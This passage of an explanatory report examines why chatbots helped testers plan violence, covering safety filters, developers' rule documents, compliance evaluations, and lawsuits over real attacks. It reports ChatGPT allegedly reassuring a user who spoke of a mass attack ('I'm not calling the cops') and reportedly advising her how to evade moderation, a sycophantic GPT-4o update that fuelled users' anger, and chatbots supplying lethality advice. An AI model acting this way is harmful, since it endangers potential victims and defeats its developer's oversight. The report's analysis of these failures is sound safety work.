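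An invented example shows how much evidence such a filter loses. Suppose one in 1,000 users is trying to uncover a surprise, and such a user is five times as likely as anyone else to ask each question. The filter blocks a message when the chance that it comes from such a user exceeds 10%. Judged separately, each question raises that chance to only about 0.5%, so the filter never blocks any of them. If the filter keeps the earlier evidence and the clues are independent, three questions multiply the odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. The chance then reaches about 11%, and the filter blocks the third question.

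Within one conversation, the simplest remedy is for the filter to read everything so far, which takes more computing power. That doesn't help if the user starts a new chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a way to carry warnings into later chats. A separate model writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of serious danger. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time.

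OpenAI tested its updates on difficult conversations that its staff had designed. Safe responses improved by these amounts:

| Test | Harm to others | Suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 16% | 50% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 52% | 39% |

OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. If 16% is a relative increase, it could mean a rise from 50% to 58%, which would still leave many failures. The 16% figure is the smallest of the four and the closest to what CCDH tested.

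The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because a mistaken note could lead ChatGPT to treat an innocent person as suspicious in a later conversation. OpenAI says users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the notes, but that test might not reveal a rare mistake with serious consequences for the person affected.

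### What filters catch

A filter can also fail when it has all the relevant information. OpenAI said in 2025 that some content had got past its filters, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was, and that the company was adjusting the thresholds.

Companies that don't build their own filters can use published ones, and these disagree considerably. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran three of them over the same answers from their five models. The table shows the share of answers that each filter marked as unsafe:

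| Subject | Llama Guard (Meta) | ShieldGemma (Google) | WildGuard (Allen AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Murder | 11.0% | 25.5% | 20.5% |
| Terrorism | 14.2% | 29.2% | 18.5% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

The overall rates are fairly close, but on assault ShieldGemma flagged three times as many answers as Llama Guard did. Two companies could therefore run the same model with different filters and end up with noticeably different products, even if neither had decided to be more permissive about violence. The table doesn't show which filter was right. One that flags more may be catching more dangerous answers or blocking more harmless ones, such as history lessons.

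Filters inside a search tool did little to reduce harmful answers in experiments by Zhan and colleagues. A Qwen model trained for accuracy gave harmful answers to 36% of 313 requests. Blocking its unsafe search queries reduced that to 31%, and removing unsafe documents from the results reduced it only to 35%. The model could still produce harmful answers from safe documents or from what it already knew. A filter on the finished reply might have caught more of them.

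### What the product knows about age

OpenAI originally wanted ChatGPT to behave the same way for everyone. By August 2025, it had begun adding protections for users it knew to be under 18, and it says its filters block more for minors and for people who haven't logged in. The same question could therefore get different treatment depending on the account.

A company can adapt its product to users' ages only if it has some information about how old they are. CCDH reports, in slides published by Better Internet for Kids, that it encountered no age verification and no confirmation of parental consent in its tests. A child could have got past an age limit by entering a false birth date. Better checks would fix that problem, but the company must also apply stricter rules to younger users.

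Snapchat's chatbot shows why the second step can't be assumed. Common Sense Media's *My AI* reports that the chatbot gave biased, incorrect, harmful or misleading content to accounts modelling underage users, and that these replies were unlikely to trigger its safeguards. This contrasts with My AI's relatively good result in CCDH's test, but much of what Common Sense Media counted had nothing to do with violence, and My AI may have changed between the tests.

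Neither test isolates the effect of age. To do that, a tester would need to send the same messages at about the same time from two accounts on the same product that differed only in stated age. A higher refusal rate on the younger account would be good evidence that the age signal was working.

### Smaller and cheaper models

Large models cost more to run, so companies have a reason to use smaller ones. Small models aren't always more permissive, but in several experiments they lost more of their caution than large ones did when researchers added search. This table shows harmful or unsafe answers as a share of all answers. The Qwen figures come from Zhan and colleagues, who gave the models a search tool. The Llama figures come from An and colleagues and cover only cases in which the added documents were safe.

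| Model | Without search or documents | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 31.3% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.3% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% |

The smaller Llama models were slightly safer than the larger ones without documents, but less safe with them. A company that compared them only by direct questions would have concluded that the cheaper model was the better choice. The largest Qwen model's rate of harmful answers also rose, to 17.3%, when the researchers always supplied documents instead of letting it decide whether to search.

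Luz de Araujo and colleagues similarly found that playing a character affected XSTest results less in larger models, though a gap remained even for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of these models are small by current standards, and nobody outside the companies can run the same comparison on the models behind the largest products.

A product may also switch models during a conversation. Microsoft says Smart Mode sends everyday questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower model that reasons first, depending on the user's intent and the conversation's complexity. OpenAI also uses routing for safety. Its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a router that sends sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to models better suited to them, and its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes moving such conversations to safer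 models.

How well this works depends on what the router classifies as sensitive and how much of the conversation it uses. A router that used only the last message would classify a request for a school map as an everyday question and send it to the fast model.

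## Developers' written rules and how closely models follow them

Every major developer forbids using its chatbots for violence, so the ban can't explain why some chatbots helped CCDH's testers far more often than others. The rules could explain part of the gap if they differ in the details, such as what a chatbot should do when someone says he hates a group of people and then asks where its members meet.

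Most of the bans are in usage policies, which companies write for their customers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibit using its services for terrorism, violence or obtaining weapons. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a map of a school in order to attack it breaks that policy whether or not ChatGPT supplies the map. Behaviour specifications describe how a model should reply, but few developers publish detailed ones.

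A chatbot that provides the map may be following a permissive rule or breaking a strict one. A company can quickly rewrite a permissive rule, but if the rule is already strict, the company has to find out why the model doesn't follow it.

### What OpenAI's rules required during CCDH's test

OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec. One version (OpenAI, 2025) is dated 27 October 2025, just before CCDH's testers started work, so it is the fairest standard for judging what ChatGPT told them. Neither users nor businesses building on the model can override the spec's strictest rules.

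One of these rules prohibits the model from giving detailed, actionable steps for harming people, whatever reason the user offers. Another requires it to refuse anyone who indicates an illicit purpose, even if it would give the same information to someone else. OpenAI illustrates this with two questions about the volume of a spherical bomb. The model should answer a user who only asks for the volume, because the calculation is school geometry, but refuse a user who wants to build the bomb. OpenAI also counts it as a violation if the model declines to help with the bomb but then calculates the volume of an ordinary sphere of the same size.

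Under OpenAI's rules, the model should assume good intentions when a request's purpose is unclear, and should never ask users to explain themselves before deciding whether to refuse. Ordinary people then don't have to justify harmless requests, but the model loses the most obvious way to resolve a doubt. OpenAI accepts that some misuse will follow. In one example, a shopkeeper asks how shoplifters operate, and the model should answer in general terms even though a thief could ask the same question. OpenAI treats a thief's use of the answer as misuse by the user, and it can respond by acting against the account.

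The Spec also covers how models should discourage violence. If a user writes that he wants to shoot someone but doesn't ask for help, OpenAI considers a bare refusal a minor fault and prefers a reply that suggests he talk to someone he trusts. If a user seems drawn to extremism, the model should try to calm things down and discourage involvement, without lecturing.

OpenAI gives clearer guidance on reading context when the danger is suicide. In one example, a user has lost his job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope. He hasn't mentioned suicide, but the model should respond with concern and not name a shop. The rule on illicit behaviour has no similar example, such as a user who rages about his classmates and then asks for a map. OpenAI had already described the skill that CCDH's test required, but its example was about suicide rather than violence.

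The Spec also bars the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes this as a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", though the company must still decide which time on the site is beneficial. OpenAI also says the model should never refuse unless the rules require it, and expects businesses that restrict their users too much to be less competitive. OpenAI therefore shares Ahmed's assumption that excessive refusal drives customers away, but forbids its model to act on commercial motives.

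### What other developers publish

Anthropic published its current constitution in January 2026, after CCDH's test, though it had already trained Claude Opus 4.5 on an earlier version. Google's guidelines for the Gemini app are much shorter. The table compares the three texts as they stood in late 2025 and early 2026.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution | Google's Gemini guidelines |
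|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest bans on violence | Detailed steps for harming people | Serious help with mass-casualty weapons or attacks on vital infrastructure | Output that enables dangerous acts, such as guides to building weapons |
| Ordinary-looking requests | Assume good intent when unclear | Picture everyone who might send the message, then weigh harm and benefit | Consider educational, artistic or scientific value |
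| Stated violent intent | Refuse, even if the information is otherwise allowed | A reason to refuse help that would otherwise be fine | No separate rule |
| Signs of youth | Extra rules for ages 13 to 17 | Adapt to strong signs, but don't guess from weak ones | Separate limits on teenagers' accounts |
| Dissuasion | Discourage extremism; answer threats supportively | Point to emergency help when life is at risk | No separate rule |
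| Engagement | Don't pursue revenue or unhelpful time on site | Don't encourage use or reliance that doesn't serve the person | No separate rule |
| Cost of refusing | Never refuse unless the rules require it | An unhelpful reply is never automatically safe | Be as helpful as possible while avoiding harm |

OpenAI added its rules for teenagers on 18 December 2025 (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). The rules probably came too late to affect most of CCDH's results.

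Anthropic reserves its absolute bans for catastrophes. It mostly lets Claude judge how to respond to requests about a single shooting or stabbing, although its usage policy forbids customers from using Claude to plan one. Claude refused most often even though Anthropic gave it more discretion over ordinary violence than OpenAI gave ChatGPT, so stricter written rules evidently don't guarantee that a chatbot will refuse more often.

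xAI, which makes Grok, asks for less caution. Its acceptable use policy forbids seriously harming human life, and its documentation for Grok 4 describes a policy of refusing when the user clearly intends to break the law while avoiding needless refusals on sensitive subjects. Under that rule, a doubtful case should get an answer. Character.AI bars users from promoting violence or terrorism. Its main rule about youth concerns access. In late November 2025, it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters.

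DeepSeek's terms forbid users to generate content that promotes violence, and Chinese regulations put a similar duty on the company. Those regulations also require providers to keep minors from becoming over-reliant on or addicted to their services. This is a more direct rule on engagement than most developers have written for themselves. Neither DeepSeek nor Mistral has published worked examples comparable to OpenAI's.

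Mistral also forbids violent use of its hosted services, but it has released many of its models under an open licence that imposes no such limit. It stated on the page for Mistral 7B Instruct, an early chat model, that the model had no moderation mechanisms. Customers using its API could choose to turn on a short safety prompt. Mistral thus left much of the decision about refusals to its customers.

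### Meta's public ban and its internal standards

A Meta spokesperson told reporters after CCDH's test that the company's policies prohibit its AIs from promoting or facilitating violent acts. The company was also working on the AI's ability to understand context and intent "even when the prompts themselves appear benign", according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. By that standard, the AI should treat a request for a map as dangerous if the rest of the conversation points to violence.

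A company's internal rules can differ from what it tells the public. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable chatbot behaviour for the staff and contractors who build and train its products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document. It allowed chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children, and to write statements demeaning people for characteristics such as race. On violence, it allowed images of adults being punched or kicked, as long as they showed no gore or death.

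Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called those examples erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and acknowledged that enforcement had been uneven. Reuters noted that the standards described what Meta considered acceptable, not necessarily ideal.

The reported passages on violence concern pictures, so they don't show that Meta allowed its chatbot to help plan an attack. But they do show why outsiders can misclassify a failure, because the internal rule may allow a reply that breaks the published one, and a contractor scoring that reply would have marked it as correct. OpenAI acknowledges that its public Spec leaves out some details, but says the Spec is fully consistent with the behaviour it intends, which is at least a claim people could hold it to.

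### Applying the rules to one conversation

Suppose a user writes that immigrants are ruining the country and that he hates Muslims most of all, then asks when the mosque on his street is open.

On a literal reading of OpenAI's 2025 Spec, the man has expressed hatred but not a plan, so his purpose is unclear and ChatGPT should assume good intentions, give the opening hours and not ask why he wants them. It should also try to discourage him if he seems drawn to extremism. A stricter reader could say that the two messages together already indicate a harmful purpose. Elsewhere in the Spec, OpenAI tells its models to lean towards treating earlier messages as still relevant when they can't tell whether the user has changed the subject. That advice is about which instructions to follow, but a model could reasonably apply it here.

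Anthropic's approach would have Claude consider everyone who might send those messages. Most are probably bigots who will never hurt anyone, a few may be complaining about parking, and a very small number may be dangerous. The mosque posts its hours on its door, so withholding them would prevent little, but an attack would be terrible. Sensible people could weigh these considerations and disagree about whether Claude should give the hours.

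xAI's rule favours answering because the man has shown no clear intent to commit a crime. Google's doesn't obviously forbid it either, since opening hours aren't a guide to anything dangerous. Meta's stated aim of reading context would count the earlier message against him, but Meta hasn't told the public by how much. The usage policies of Character.AI, DeepSeek and Mistral would forbid the man to plan an attack, but don't settle what the chatbot should do with his question.

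If he also writes that he is going to make them pay in blood, OpenAI's and xAI's rules require a refusal, and Anthropic's give a strong reason for one. Meta's ban on facilitating violence and Google's ban on enabling dangerous acts would also apply. All five developers' rules favor refusal once the threat is explicit, and they leave the most room for judgment when a message stops just short of an explicit threat.

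CCDH's scripts probably fell on both sides of that line. One user asked Meta AI how to make women "pay" before requesting a school map and a place to buy a gun, while other clues were slurs or grievances. Some of the help ChatGPT gave may therefore have been within OpenAI's rules. If CCDH released the conversations, it would be easy to score each reply against the Spec and count those that followed it.

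### Stress-testing a specification

Written rules can also conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. Most of the team worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They started with 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. They then had three AI models write requests in which the two values conflicted, along with versions in which the user clearly favoured one side. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios.

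Twelve models then answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each of the two values, another model scored every answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each value, took the larger of the two as the measure of disagreement, and counted 1.5 or more as high. If half the models scored 1 and half scored 4, for example, the standard deviation would be 1.5. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 scenarios.

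Zhang and colleagues tested whether disagreement pointed to faults in the rules by having three AI judges compare the OpenAI models' answers with a pre-October 2025 version of the Model Spec. An answer failed if most judges rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| | Random scenarios | Scenarios that divided OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the five models failed | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All five failed | 1.1% | 5.1% |

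Most of the increase in the bottom row may mean that the divisive scenarios were harder, since they produced many more failures of every kind. Among scenarios in which any model failed, all five failed 4.6% of the time in the random set (1.1 ÷ 23.9) and 6.2% of the time in the divisive set. This makes it less convincing to treat the increase as a sign of contradictions in the Spec, as the paper does on the grounds that if five different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer could have satisfied them.

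The individual examples are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues often found that the instruction to assume good intentions conflicted with the safety rules. When information could help a researcher or a criminal and the Spec didn't list that particular danger, the model broke one of these principles whether it answered or refused. The three judges also disagreed about what the Spec meant, and any two reached the same verdict only 68% to 77% of the time. A developer that uses AI judges to turn such rules into rewards could therefore train its model on inconsistent signals.

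In one example closer to violence, a user in danger asked how to make weapons for self-defence. All five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect himself. The judges passed every reply. The rule required a refusal but didn't specify how much to help the user afterwards.

The developers' models also differed in how they refused. OpenAI's o3 gave flat refusals more often than any other model, while Claude models usually explained themselves or offered an alternative. On chemical risks, OpenAI's models tended to refuse in a single sentence. Claude 4 Opus refused unusually often on biology, which the paper attributes to a separate filter rather than the model itself. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often gave answers unlike the other models', because Grok tended to comply with requests the others refused, while Claude refused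 requests the others treated as harmless.

These results can't be used to rank the developers on violent requests, because the models that wrote the scenarios often refused to write dangerous ones, leaving the most serious risks underrepresented. The test is more useful for explaining discouragement, because models can follow the same safety rule and still say very different things to the user.

### How often models follow their developers' rules

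In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), a Stanford-led team, tested whether a company's models follow its rules, as judged by the company's own models. This gives the company little reason to call the judge biased against it. The team split three rule documents into separate statements, used GPT-4.1 to write prompts testing each one, and kept 20 prompts per statement. They tested 16 models from six developers.

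By this measure, Anthropic's models followed Anthropic's rules 82% of the time, OpenAI's followed OpenAI's 76% of the time, and Google's scored 64%. The Google figure is the least informative because the researchers used rules that DeepMind had written in 2022 for a research chatbot called Sparrow, so Gemini may have scored badly on rules that Google never meant it to follow. The researchers also chose prompts that would produce a range of good and bad answers, so these figures don't measure how often the models follow the rules in everyday use.

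The judges sometimes applied a rule too literally. OpenAI's rule on preventing imminent harm called for a disclaimer and generic safety advice. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked them down for being too specific, even though the instructions could help a bystander save a life. Nearly every model scored badly on that rule, and a reader who saw only the scores could wrongly conclude that the models were indifferent to people dying.

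Ahmed and colleagues also found a difference that could be one reason Claude discouraged CCDH's testers far more often than ChatGPT did. In the version of OpenAI's Model Spec they used, refusals were supposed to be about one sentence long and free of preaching, with exceptions for risky situations. GPT models did well on this rule, while Claude models did badly because they explained themselves at length, even though they followed the Spec better overall. A habit of giving short refusals would leave little room to talk someone out of an attack. By October 2025, many of OpenAI's examples paired a refusal with an explanation or an alternative, but models trained under the older rule may have kept the habit of refusing briefly.

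OpenAI now publishes scores for how closely its models follow its Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested the models on 596 short conversations covering every section of the Spec that applies to text. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Instant in 82% and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%. Two later models scored 84% and 87%. An OpenAI model did the grading. The scores count every failure equally, whether a chatbot writes three haiku when told to write one or helps a bomber, and they don't reflect how often each situation arises. Guo and Wolfe therefore warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

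Still, these were simple everyday requests with no attempt to trick the model, and even the best model broke the rules in about one case in nine. OpenAI gives several reasons. Training can lag behind a new rule, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour and can't cover every situation. A model can also learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then fail in new situations, which is the failed generalisation that Wei and colleagues described.

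### Permissive rules and broken rules

Several of the known failures broke rules that were already strict. In one of CCDH's conversations, about attacks on synagogues, ChatGPT gave specific advice on making a weapon more lethal, according to the Irish Examiner. OpenAI's rules prohibited such advice whatever the user's purpose. Meta AI gave a list of gun shops and two shooting ranges to the user who wanted to punish women. Meta said it had fixed the problem, which suggests that its rules didn't allow the reply. Claude and ChatGPT helped people abuse a partner more readily than a stranger, although their developers' published rules made no exception for partners.

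Mistral fits the other explanation better. It released a chat model that it openly described as unmoderated and left the safety prompt to its customers. Its small model followed a rule against abusive messages once Lyu and colleagues stated it, but Mistral hadn't given the model such a rule that worked by default.

OpenAI has since revised both its rules and its training, which suggests that it found fault with both. The version of the rules dated 29 October 2026 is organised around five values, including harm minimisation, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how the model should use earlier conversations and other evidence to judge what a person intends, the skill CCDH's testers found lacking. Mowshowitz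 (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the old and new texts similar in philosophy and practice. The man asking about the mosque is a hard case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples teach little about hard cases because their answers are obvious.

OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect its updated Model Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

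The day after the new Spec came out, OpenAI announced a different kind of rule for teenagers. ChatGPT will give users it classifies as teens less information about weapons and security systems, even in chats that seem harmless, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026). This rule doesn't depend on the model picking up on earlier messages. A 15-year-old who hunts with his father will get worse answers, which OpenAI has evidently decided to accept. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that the company will also limit reconstructions of past mass attacks and plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. If that report includes how often the safeguards fail, outsiders could begin checking whether the new rules are working.

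For the large American developers, then, models' failure to reliably follow strict rules explains the clearest failures better than permissive rules do. Anthropic and OpenAI both treated stated violent intent as a reason to refuse, yet ChatGPT helped CCDH's testers about twice as often as Claude did. Differences in the rules' wording could explain part of that gap, mainly in conversations where the user expressed hatred without a threat. The rest must come from how well each company got its model and product to follow the rules.

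Researchers could separate the two failures more clearly by rerunning CCDH's scripts with the developer's rules in the system prompt and having people who know those rules mark which replies the rules allow. If ChatGPT refused far more often with the Spec in its prompt, its training hadn't taught it to apply the rules unprompted. If it kept providing maps and the human judges thought the Spec permitted that, OpenAI would need to change the Spec.

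## Company records, lawsuits and attacks

The best proof that a company has loosened a safeguard to keep its users would be in its own records, such as a memo or product test results. Outsiders rarely see these, but OpenAI has published an account of one of its mistakes, a lawsuit has made some of Meta's internal messages public, and bereaved families have quoted chat logs in court.

These records aren't equally reliable. A company document is good evidence of what the company did, but weaker evidence of why. A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, contains allegations, and the plaintiff's lawyers choose which messages to quote. A press report is only as reliable as the reporter's sources. Witnesses can be punished for lying under oath, but little sworn testimony about chatbots exists because few of the lawsuits have reached trial.

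### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version was very flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

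The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is a real example of one reward competing with another, as in the log-odds formula. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

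Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the standard test results were good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reaction, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI has admitted that it gave users' approval more weight than its own testers' doubts. It has not said that the update refused fewer violent requests. Before launch, the update had to pass OpenAI's safety tests, which focus on malicious users. The model may therefore have become more flattering without becoming more willing to help attackers, much as the warm models trained by Ibrahim and colleagues did. Fuelling a user's anger is closer to the encouragement CCDH found on Character.AI than to supplying a school map.

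### Reports about return visits

Ratings measure whether people liked a reply, not whether they came back. In November 2025, the New York Times reported, based on interviews with current and former employees, that OpenAI had tested several versions of the April update and that users were more likely to return daily to the version it chose. In its own account, OpenAI confirms that such tests record "usage patterns" but doesn't mention return visits as a reason for the launch.

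The newspaper also described an internal message from October 2025 in which the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. If the press report is accurate, managers believed they were losing users because the chatbot was safer. The report doesn't show which safeguards, if any, they changed in response.

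Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar point publicly that month. He wrote that the company had restricted ChatGPT out of concern for mental health, which had made it less enjoyable for many users. OpenAI would now relax the restrictions, he wrote, because it had better tools for handling the risks. The post is unusually direct evidence that a developer weighs caution against users' enjoyment, but it was about mental health and adult content. OpenAI's rules continued to forbid help with violence.

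### Raine v. OpenAI

Malik recounts in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In an amended complaint in October, they alleged that the company had twice weakened its rules on self-harm before his death to keep users talking.

Published documents show that OpenAI changed its rules on discussing self-harm, but the motive is an allegation. Its early guidelines required the model to refuse such discussions. The first Model Spec, from May 2024, instructed it to stay in the conversation, and the February 2025 version treated suicide as a subject requiring care rather than a forbidden one. OpenAI could have made these changes for a better reason, because a flat refusal can leave a suicidal person feeling abandoned. Anthropic also trained Claude not to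 withdraw from these conversations.

OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. Particle News' *OpenAI disputes liability in teen suicide case* reports that the company said the chatbot had pointed him to crisis help more than 100 times, and argued that he had misused the product and had earlier risk factors. The company also relied on Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for content that others provide. The family's lawyers responded that GPT-4o had discouraged him from seeking help in other messages. Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend crisis help many times and still discourage it in other messages.

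Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted more than 50 similar lawsuits against OpenAI by September 2026. In one, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. A federal judge refused to dismiss that lawsuit in April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The dispute was about whether the family could run two lawsuits at once, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the allegation is true.

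### Meta, Character.AI and the Federal Trade Commission

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in 2023 over dangers to children on its social networks. In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal Meta messages about AI companions, which the state had quoted in a court filing. Members of Meta's child-safety staff had objected to romantic chatbots. Other employees wrote that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted fewer restrictions than staff had proposed and had rejected parental controls for turning the chatbots off. Meta replied that the state had chosen the messages selectively.

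In these company documents, employees describe their chief executive's views second-hand. The reason they gave was that Zuckerberg wanted to emphasise choice and avoid censorship. He may also have wanted teenagers to spend more time with the chatbots, but the employees didn't give that as the reason. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. The verdict concerned Meta's social networks, not its chatbots.

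In a December 2024 lawsuit in Texas, a family alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had told a 17-year-old that it could understand why children kill their parents, after he complained about limits on his screen time. In another lawsuit, Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had killed himself, accused the company of designing its app to make children dependent on it. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others, so the company did not have to explain its design choices to a jury.

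The US Federal Trade Commission can demand such explanations without suing. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement with their companion chatbots, how they test for harm to children, and how they enforce age limits. The commission issued the orders as part of a study, without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The answers could show whether any company measured how many users it lost because of its safeguards, but the commission doesn't have to publish the answers.

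These public records show that OpenAI let user approval influence its training and launch decisions, and that managers at OpenAI and Meta resisted or regretted some restrictions. None of the records links those pressures to refusals of violent requests, or shows a company making its chatbot more willing to help with violence so that people would keep using it.

### Four attacks in 2025

On New Year's Day 2025, a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which injured seven bystanders. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) reports that an OpenAI investigator looked for his account after police named him. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him publicly available information and warned him against harmful or illegal acts.

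If both statements are right, this was hedged compliance. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm linked to AI, describes the information as general and available elsewhere. Its editors usually require that the harm would not have happened without the AI system. They doubted that this case met that standard but included it anyway.

In May 2025, a pupil stabbed three others at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. The AI Incident Database lists ChatGPT as "reportedly" used in the planning and links to 13 press reports, which don't establish what share of the attacker's requests ChatGPT answered.

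Three days before the Pirkkala stabbing, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. An FBI agent stated in an affidavit that records from an AI chat program showed research into explosives. The affidavit didn't name the program, so this case is better evidence that an attacker used a chatbot than evidence about any particular company's safeguards.

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. According to press reports on the accused man's chat logs, he had asked ChatGPT how the country would react to a shooting there and when the student union was busiest. OpenAI said the chatbot had given factual answers that were widely available online and had not encouraged violence. A victim's family alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting, and OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, Law360 reports. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits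 claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that Florida has also opened a criminal investigation into the company.

The question about the student union is a dual-use request like those in CCDH's test. It is alarming only alongside the question about a shooting. If the reports are right, the Florida case supports the weak-context explanation better than any laboratory test does. But it matters whether he asked both questions in the same conversation.

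### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and a member of staff at the local secondary school, and then herself. Eight months earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI's automated system had flagged her account over conversations about gun violence, and the company banned her without telling the police.

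Staff had debated whether to report her. Mother Jones (2026) reports that company leaders decided the case didn't meet OpenAI's threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk. The victims' families allege that the investigators who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the police. In complaints filed in September 2026, they also allege that the company's public relations leadership overruled the investigators.

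OpenAI admits the debate and the decision but denies that public relations had anything to do with it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Bond that the claim about Chris Lehane, who oversees public relations, was "absolutely false". The families make that claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove. Even if they are right, the motive would have been the company's reputation rather than engagement, and the decision was about calling the police, not how ChatGPT replied.

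The Tumbler Ridge shooter got around her ChatGPT ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after police had released her name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). GAO's investigators later got their plans despite the same kind of safeguard, but the shooter went on to kill people after evading it.

### What ChatGPT told her

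On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California rejected OpenAI's request to keep secret the conversations quoted in the families' complaints. *'Barbie with a body count'* (Johnson, 2026) describes excerpts from the newly public complaints. The complaints are allegations, but OpenAI also holds the documents they quote and could correct any misquotation.

In spring 2025, the user told ChatGPT that she thought about carrying out a mass-casualty attack. The chatbot allegedly replied that violent thoughts without any intention to act were more common than people realise. She wrote back that she enjoyed the thoughts and sometimes thought about acting on them. In another exchange, after she mentioned having guns, it allegedly told her that she had "bridged fantasy and reality" and that this was dangerous. When she discussed attacking a shopping mall and asked what would stop her, it allegedly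 said that it was taking her seriously but added, "I'm not calling the cops."

Missed context can't explain those last two replies, because ChatGPT had put the clues together and said so. By this account, it then reassured her that nobody would find out. The replies resemble the hedged answers in the direct tests, but they also sound like a chatbot playing a loyal confidant. The withdrawn GPT-4o update can't be the main cause, since it was live for only a few days and the exchanges went on for months.

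It is less clear how much practical help she got. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had told her how to avoid OpenAI's moderation and how to make a gun with a 3D printer, according to 凤凰网. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the judge allowed the parties to black out specific guidance on making explosives or other weapons. This suggests that the filings contain some such guidance, but it doesn't show whether she used it.

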